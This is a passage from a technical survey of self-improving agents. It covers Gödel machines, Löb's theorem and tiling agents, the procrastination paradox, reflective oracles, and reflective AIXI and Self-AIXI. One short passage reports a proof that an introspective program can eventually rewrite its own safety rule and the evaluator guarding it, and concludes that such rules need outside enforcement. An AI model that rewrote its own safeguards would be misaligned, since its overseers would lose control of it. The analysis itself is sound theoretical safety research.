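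Steunebrink was also unsure how well existing theorem provers would work in a Gödel machine. They are usually designed to reason about things that do not change, but here they would have to reason about a system that includes the prover itself as it runs. He doubted that one could simply start such a machine and wait, and was working on a different design that would grow under human supervision. Nobody has completed a full Gödel machine.

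### An introspective program with the same guarantee

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reach the Gödel machine from another direction. They start with a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for at most $T$ steps, scores the result with an evaluator $V$ and writes a new version with a modifier $M$. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If $f_T$ is the simulator and $\varphi_\omega$ is the function that program $\omega$ computes, then

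$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

Zhang and colleagues align this program with the Gödel machine by replacing $V$ with a proof checker and $M$ with a proof searcher, and by supplying the axioms and the utility function from outside. The checker accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline has not passed. Zhang and colleagues then prove that the two designs are equivalent, meaning that both start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and behave identically in between. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore applies to both. The equivalence is unsurprising, because the proof checker and proof searcher are the working parts of a Gödel machine.

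The alignment removes much of the introspective program's flexibility. The original $V$ could be any computable test of the simulated behaviour, and $M$ could use methods such as simulated annealing or reinforcement learning. The aligned program must ignore a change that looks good in every simulation but has no proof. It also depends on outsiders for its axioms and its goal.

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as $T$ grows. This seems to conflict with their theorem that every rewrite of the aligned program is globally optimal. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns programs that evaluate changes with a limited simulation and the second those that require a proof. Even with a proof, a rewrite is optimal only in Schmidhuber's sense, relative to the axioms and the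 searcher.

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own workings that the construction requires. They also prove that an introspective program can eventually rewrite any part of its own source, including a safety rule and the evaluator meant to protect it. They note that a Gödel machine's axioms can be rewritten too, and conclude that a rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside the program.

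## Trusting a successor: the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

A machine that replaces itself with a more intelligent program cannot first work out everything that program will do, because it would then already be as intelligent. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. Theorists call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The online entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

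Formal proof is one way to model such trust, because a proof can show that all of a program's actions have some property without listing the actions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied such proofs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their view that proof is the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors, although real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on it.

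### The suggester-verifier agent

In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares define a simple agent that acts on proofs. It has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which gives a default action such as doing nothing, and a suggester, an intelligent program that the agent does not fully trust. After an observation $o$, the suggester may propose an action $a$ together with a proof of the target theorem

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

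where $EU$ is expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof must be in a fixed formal theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action $a$. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. The agent never has to calculate $EU$, because the proofs only need its definition. As long as the theorems of $T$ are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

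Now suppose that action $a$ installs a successor of the same design. The successor's policy is $\pi'$, its fallback policy is $\pi'_{fb}$, and it accepts proofs in a theory $T'$. The original agent could justify installing it as follows:

1. The value of $a$ is the average of what the successor achieves, $EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$, over the observations $o'$ it may make. A further term covers the chance that the successor breaks down.
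2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least the value of the original fallback.
3. After every observation, the successor's actual action is at least as good as its fallback action.
4. Therefore $a$ is at least as good as the original fallback, which is the target theorem.

For example, suppose the original fallback is worth 0.5. The successor breaks down with probability 0.1, giving a utility of 0. Otherwise, its own fallback is worth 0.6 after any observation. If the successor used only its fallback, its expected utility would be 0.54. Step 3 guarantees that its actual choices achieve at least this much.

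Fallenstein and Soares assume that $T$ can prove steps 1 and 2, which are facts about the environment. Step 3 has to come from the successor's source code. The code shows that the successor either takes its fallback action or has found a proof in $T'$ that its action is at least as good. In the second case, the agent knows only that $T'$ proves the inequality. To conclude that the inequality is true, it needs another premise:

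$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi \quad\text{for every statement } \varphi$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ means "$T'$ proves $\varphi$". In the agent's terms, whatever its successor proves is true.

If the successor were a short fixed program, the agent could use $T$ to work out each of the successor's actions and check them directly, without this premise. The premise matters for successors that the agent cannot simulate.

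### Löb's theorem

The successor would naturally use the same theory as the original, so that $T' = T$, but no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the premise about itself. When $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$, the premise amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves $0=1$, which means that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, $T$ cannot prove this.

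Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the result to all statements:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

A theory $T$ can therefore prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

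1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, then it also proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, because the two are equivalent.
2. If $T$ proves $\psi$, then it also proves $\Box\psi$, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of $\varphi$. The theory $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so $T \vdash \Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
3. Combining this with the assumption gives $T \vdash \Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. But $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
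4. Hence $T$ proves $\Box\psi$, and by step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

For the suggester-verifier agent, $\varphi$ is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If $T$ proved the premise about itself for all such statements, it would also prove the statements themselves. The successor's fallback would then be provably the worst possible policy, and the agent would approve any action the suggester proposed. If $T$ is ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the premise is unavailable and the argument stops at step 3, so the agent cannot use the argument to approve even an obviously safe successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

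The obstacle also affects much simpler kinds of trust. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine can conclude that $A$ is provable, but not that $A$ is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it knows that the check will succeed. This may be impossible in practice, because a short argument can establish that a proof exists even when the proof itself is far too long to check.

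Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to some maximum length, so considering only such proofs, as any real machine must, does not avoid the obstacle. The bounded theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them do so, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists for large enough $k$, so both cooperate. How large $k$ must be is unclear, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the lengths of the proofs involved as an open problem.

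### The procrastination paradox

One could add the premise to $T$ anyway and hope that the resulting inconsistency never matters in practice. Fallenstein and Soares show how it could matter, using the example of an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. At each step the agent can press the button, which is worth 1, or wait, which leaves everything unchanged until the next step. Its fallback action is to press.

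The agent considers waiting. It reasons that at the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. It trusts its later self's proofs, so it concludes that the button will eventually be pressed in either case. It therefore judges waiting to be as good as pressing, and waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

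The formal version defines the value of waiting as the value of whatever the agent does next. If the agent always waits, this makes the value of waiting equal to itself, an equation that any number satisfies, including 1. In the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant describes the mistake as an induction without a base case. Each agent passes the task to the next, but no agent has to do it.

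A deadline removes the paradox by supplying the base case. If the button must be pressed within ten steps, the agent at the tenth step has no later self to rely on. Discounting also removes the paradox. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.9, while pressing now is worth 1. Discounting makes utility continuous in the sense Wyeth and Hutter require.

Some participants doubted that the paradox matters, since no real agent can put something off for ever. Others replied that a person sees that the button must be pressed now, so a formalism that doesn't capture this leaves out part of human reasoning. The paradox is at least a useful test, because it exposes a form of trust that can justify a false conclusion. An agent that uses ZFC passes the test because it cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore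 describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. A good repair for the obstacle has to allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

### Giving each successor a different theory

The simplest repair gives the successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't approve another in this way. Starting with a higher theory only delays this. An agent that began with $T_{1000}$ and rewrote itself every day would reach $T_0$ in less than three years. Each rewrite also weakens the theory the agent reasons in, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

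Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could go on approving successors indefinitely, and they called these tiling agents because the same design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Fallenstein made progress in 2013 by finding an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements and satisfy

$$T_n \vdash \Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for a restricted class of statements $\varphi$. These have the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a program can decide whether $\psi(\ell)$ holds for any given $\ell$. An example is "for every $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world in the first $\ell$ steps", provided that the environment is computable. The numbers now go up instead of down, so the agent never runs out of theories.

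The restriction helps because a finite calculation can refute any false statement of this form. If $T_{n+1}$ proved a false one, it would also prove the result of that calculation, and so it would be inconsistent. Believing a successor's theorems of this form therefore requires only believing that its theory is consistent. The statement "the button will be pressed at some time" does not have this form, since no finite period without a press refutes it.

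To use this result, the agent's target theorem must also have the restricted form. Fallenstein and Soares achieve this with discounted utility. Let $EU(o,a,t)$ be the utility received $t$ steps after choosing $a$, and let the discount weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum. The new target theorem is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

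This is equivalent to an infinite set of finite comparisons, one for each pair of cut-off times $m$ and $m'$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{m'}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The left-hand side assumes that the proposed action earns full utility after its cut-off, and the right-hand side assumes that the fallback earns nothing after its own. Both assumptions favour the proposed action, but if it is worse than the fallback, calculating enough steps of each will still show this. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weight remaining after eight steps is about 0.004, so calculating eight steps of each option would show that an action is worse if it falls short of the fallback by at least 0.01.

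An agent of this kind can justify an endless sequence of rewrites, but it must discount the future, have computable utilities and weights, and give each successor a different theory from its own. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that certain causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) satisfy this kind of proof's assumptions about the environment. Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

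### Why Gödel machines face the same obstacle

A Gödel machine is almost a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to keep running as a Gödel machine. If a proposed rewrite would install another Gödel machine with the same theory, the current machine has to trust that theory, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. Fallenstein and Soares note that the machine could avoid the problem by accepting only successors with weaker theories, but they consider this undesirable.

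The fallback also causes trouble. To prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on, the machine needs an upper limit on how well carrying on could turn out. But it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, and if the theory is inconsistent, the proof searcher might approve any program, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is better.

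Suppose 100 hours remain and the machine could switch to a program that earns 2 per hour, for a total of 200. To switch, it would have to prove that carrying on with its current program earns less than 200. But it cannot prove that its searcher won't use a contradiction to install a program that earns 3 per hour after only one hour. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite do no harm, also needs an upper limit on what carrying on would earn.

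Some rewrites can still pass. If a program would earn the highest possible reward at every step, carrying on without switching to it cannot earn more, whatever the searcher does. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also remains true because it concerns only rewrites that the machine can prove to be improvements, though the obstacle may leave very few of these.

### Changing the logic

Weaver proposed that agents should reason about whether a statement $A$ is assertible, written $\boxdot A$, meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. Weaver's formal system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it lacks the general rule that whatever is assertible is true. Weaver then added the rule that if a proof of $A$ would permit the agent to do something, so would a proof of $\boxdot A$. With this rule, the machine with the theorem-proving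 assistant can act on the assistant's report without checking the proof.

This does not yet let the machine permit another agent to act, because it would have to endorse every judgement the other agent might make. Weaver's cautious suggestion is to let the other agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this might mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

Weaver also offers a solution for successors that do act. Each agent $i$ must prove that its action makes the goal assertible $\kappa_i$ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."). Trusting a successor adds one layer of assertibility, so the axioms state that $\kappa_i = \kappa_{i+1} + 1$ for every $i$. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because a sequence of whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and a large enough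 $\kappa_1$ satisfies those, so the axioms are consistent. In effect, the agents count down from a very large, unspecified number.

Two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also allow an endless sequence of agents whose reasoning power never falls below a fixed level. Weaver calls the constructions clever but finds they too have a "nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable without fundamentally changing the problem.

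Ahrenbach applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The theorem needs self-referential sentences and three other conditions. The agent's beliefs must be closed under deduction, the agent must believe every theorem of the logic, and it must have positive introspection (whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it). The most popular logics meet all three conditions, and they become contradictory if the agent can also form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach's two alternatives drop positive introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it.

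This is little help to a proof-based agent, for which positive introspection comes automatically. If a theory proves a statement, it can also prove that it does so, as in step 2 of the proof of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's logics also keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which leads to a contradiction if the agent can form the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which makes it true. But this argument is a proof in the logic, and the agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent does know it. This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. It does not use positive introspection, so avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to keep the logic free of contradiction for such agents.

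### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that the theorem's proof relies on deductions that lose no certainty, while chains of probabilistic deductions can lose it. Suppose an agent counts a statement as believed when its probability is at least 0.99. If $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" both have probability 0.99, $B$ may have a probability of only 0.98, which is too low for the agent to count it as believed.

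Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues used probabilities in 2013 to let a system describe its own beliefs. Their reflection principle states that, for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

The system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, but not necessarily of their exact values. This uncertainty about exact values prevents a contradiction. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is below 0.5". If the probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so would give $G$ probability 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would give $G$ probability 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5, and the system is unsure whether the value is slightly lower.

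Fallenstein found that this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The discussion of reflective oracles shows how this happens in a related model. Let $B_i$ be the event that agent $i$ or some later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press if it gives $B_{i+1}$ a probability below 1, and may do anything otherwise. If $B_i$ had a probability below 1, so would $B_{i+1}$. Agent $i$ would then press, making $B_i$ certain, so every $B_i$ must have probability 1. But then no agent has to press, and they can all consistently be certain that somebody will press the button while nobody does.

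Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives an agent probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. It treats these probabilities as market prices, so a contract that pays 1 if a statement is true might cost 0.7. Programs called traders buy and sell these contracts. An algorithm sets the prices so that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any simple pattern that the prices missed for ever, so the prices must eventually reflect such patterns.

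The same argument makes a logical inductor trust its future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 0.9, it already gives the statement a probability of about 0.9 or more. This is close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no indication of how long one must wait, and Demski and colleagues note that the early probabilities can be almost anything. Trusting one's later beliefs is also different from trusting one's later actions, and logical induction lacks a suitable decision theory. At any time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a full description of its own next set of beliefs would be far longer than any of those statements.

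*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explores a different idea, estimators that revise their guesses in response to arguments that fall short of proof. For such an estimator, an argument that a good argument for $X$ exists might already count as evidence for $X$. The paper finds no obstruction like Löb's theorem here, but acknowledges that nobody can investigate the question properly without a clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

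### Tiling for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change itself. Many such agents have one. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth \$45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying loses \$10 and gains nothing, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

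Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version chooses the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using this version never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves. This condition excludes Soares's Omega, which inspected the robot's registers. The result holds because, for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so has the same utility. But this agent works out all its future actions in advance, so it never has to trust a successor it cannot predict.

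A more realistic version chooses each action separately when it is needed, which can lead to poor coordination. In one example, the agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. It chooses red if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red.

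Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such problems do not arise and prove a second theorem. Suppose the agent can take an action today that also fixes its response to one later observation. By fairness, this is worth the same as taking the equivalent ordinary action today and happening to give the same response later, so it cannot be worth more than the best possible pair of today's action and later response. If the agent expects its later self to choose well enough to match that pair, it gains nothing by fixing the response now. The agent needs to know only how it will make the later choice, not what it will choose.

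The assumption about the later self is very strong, because it requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the estimate be too low by at most $\varepsilon$. If the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent can then expect to gain at most $\varepsilon$ by modifying itself.

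Under these theorems, the agent might also still modify itself when it sees no advantage either way. And the theorems cover only very simple modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can allow more, but that some limits will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

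## Agents that can predict themselves: reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and MUPI

Löb's theorem prevents a proof-based agent from certifying a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. AIXI has a similar difficulty with prediction, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute AIXI's own actions. The worlds it considers therefore don't include one that contains a second AIXI. The theorems about AIXI's learning don't cover such a world, because they require the true world to be among those AIXI considers, a condition called a "grain of truth".

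### The grain-of-truth problem

This difficulty was known before AIXI. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each choosing a best response to its beliefs about the others. They proved that if every player's beliefs give positive probability to the others' actual strategies, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. To meet this condition, the players need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of this kind.

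A small one exists for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent's payoffs in each round are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect first, which is a strategy of the same kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the best response may fall outside this class of strategies if one adds tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player that has defected may then want to cooperate once to see whether its opponent will forgive it, and no strategy in the class does that.

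Adding the missing strategy to one agent's hypotheses leaves the other agent's hypotheses incomplete. Suppose agents A and B both have beliefs over some class of strategies, and A's best response is outside it. B adds A's strategy to its hypotheses. B's best response then becomes a strategy that A has not considered. When A adds that strategy, A's best response changes again, so B's hypotheses no longer include it.

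If the agents predict each other by running each other's programs, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither agent ever acts. A halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop, does not help, because it works only for programs that do not use it, and both agents would use it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself. A query $(T, x, p)$ asks whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability above $p$. Programs may flip coins, and $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it can consult the oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

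$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

When neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random. Neither holds when the probability is exactly $p$, and this can also happen when $T$ might run for ever.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" with a probability below 0.5, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. If it answered "yes" with a probability above 0.5, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. The only consistent oracle answers "yes" exactly half the time, and the program then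 outputs 1 half the time.

The oracle also removes the missing probability that complicates Solomonoff induction. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer "yes" for every $p$ below 0.3 and "no" for every $p$ above 0.5. Between those values it can use a threshold, such as 0.4, and treat the program as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Other programs can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so every hypothesis gives probabilities that sum to one.

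Matching pennies shows how two agents can use the oracle to predict each other. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities with which they show heads. Each player $i$ has a test program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(U_i(\text{heads}) - U_i(\text{tails}) + 1\big)$$

where $U_i$ is the player's expected winnings. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5, and shows heads if the answer is "yes". For player 1, heads wins with probability $s_2$ and tails with probability $1 - s_2$, so the test program outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. For player 2, the probability is $1 - s_1$.

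Suppose $s_2$ were 0.6. The oracle would have to answer "yes" to player 1, so $s_1$ would be 1. Player 2's test program would then never output 1, so the oracle would have to answer "no" to player 2, and $s_2$ would be 0 instead of 0.6. Any value of $s_2$ other than 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. With $s_1 = s_2 = 0.5$, both queries are exact ties, and the oracle may answer each by flipping a fair coin. A test program can sample the opponent's move with one more query, so neither player has to simulate the other's reasoning and both always reach a decision.

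Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. They see this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. But when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. If two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another both to the right. The theory assumes this coordination and doesn't explain how the agents achieve it.

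The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm whose answers converge to a reflective oracle. It starts with partial oracles that answer only the first $k$ queries, to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It can check in finite time whether these answers conflict with what the programs in those queries have output in their first $k$ steps. It then extends a consistent partial oracle by one query, and backtracks when no extension is consistent. There are finitely many partial oracles for each $k$, so it returns to each $k$ only finitely often.

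A reflective oracle is therefore limit computable, and it cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could use it to work out the oracle's answer about that program and then do the opposite. The oracle could not avoid this contradiction by answering at random, because the program would never behave randomly.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain-of-truth solution

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), the predictor and its hypotheses can query the same reflective oracle, so the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the predictor itself. One such world always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. An ordinary computable predictor would be wrong there every time, but the reflective predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 0.5. Because the probabilities are then equal, the oracle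 picks a bit at random, which makes the prediction correct.

Reflective AIXI plans with this kind of predictor. It chooses between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by applying the matching-pennies test to their values instead of to expected winnings. If one action is better, the oracle must name it. If they tie, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

Leike and Hutter showed that ties are also the reason AIXI is not limit computable. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem because its oracle settles ties and is limit computable. An algorithm can therefore approximate the probabilities with which reflective AIXI acts. Mainly for this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

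Leike and colleagues used the same construction to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their class consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including every ordinary computable environment. They proved that the Bayesian mixture over the class is also in the class, once the oracle fills in its missing probability. They also proved that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. A world that contains several Bayes-optimal agents is therefore in the class, and each agent gives it positive prior probability.

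A grain of truth is not enough for good play when the agents must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could do so by learning player 1's pattern. Neither ever changes, because both have dogmatic priors under which any departure from their current policy probably leads to hell.

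Thompson sampling solves this, as it does for a single agent. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents in a computable multi-agent environment use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that an agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to one. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never arise, since they cannot learn about them.

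*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a known game repeated forever. Leike and colleagues had said that convergence followed immediately there, but had not constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues constructed it and proved that ordinary Bayesian agents come close to an equilibrium without Thompson sampling. They also found that the agents do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed that they do.

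This is surprising because a Bayes-optimal agent never needs to act randomly, whereas the only equilibrium of matching pennies is random. Again, this happens because the oracle breaks exact ties. A deterministic policy would also be optimal for an agent that is indifferent between heads and tails, but that policy may be outside the class, and then the other player would not be guaranteed to learn to predict it.

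Ties also explain how the result fits with earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if small random real numbers change the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, which rules out arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the agents' beliefs, through its treatment of programs that never halt, until two actions tie exactly. This removes the contradiction, but agents without an oracle have nothing to adjust their beliefs in this way.

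Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest that it might also hold for members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own policy

AIXI plans as if it will take the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour instead. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over the policies it might be following, which it updates by observing its own actions. It then chooses

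$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and behaving afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a common method in reinforcement learning, in which a program plans by an expensive search and then trains a model to imitate the results, so that the next search can be narrower. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, with no search at all.

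Self-AIXI improves only its present action, but the improvements can build on each other. Each better action becomes evidence about its policy, and that evidence changes the value of the actions that lead up to it. The "sink or swim" example in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows how this can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

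Suppose staying is worth 0.6, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes that it will choose well in the water, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50 per cent chance of swimming, it values jumping at 0.5 and stays. It would swim if it jumped, because swimming is the better action once it is in the water. But it would come to value jumping more highly only if a few waves washed it off the island and it saw itself swim.

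Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour becomes as good as AIXI's under two strong assumptions. First, they assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that $\zeta$ ranges over, but they gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using a reflective oracle. Second, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that, in the island example, amounts to the agent knowing it would swim if it jumped, without ever having jumped. Wyeth calls this condition inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

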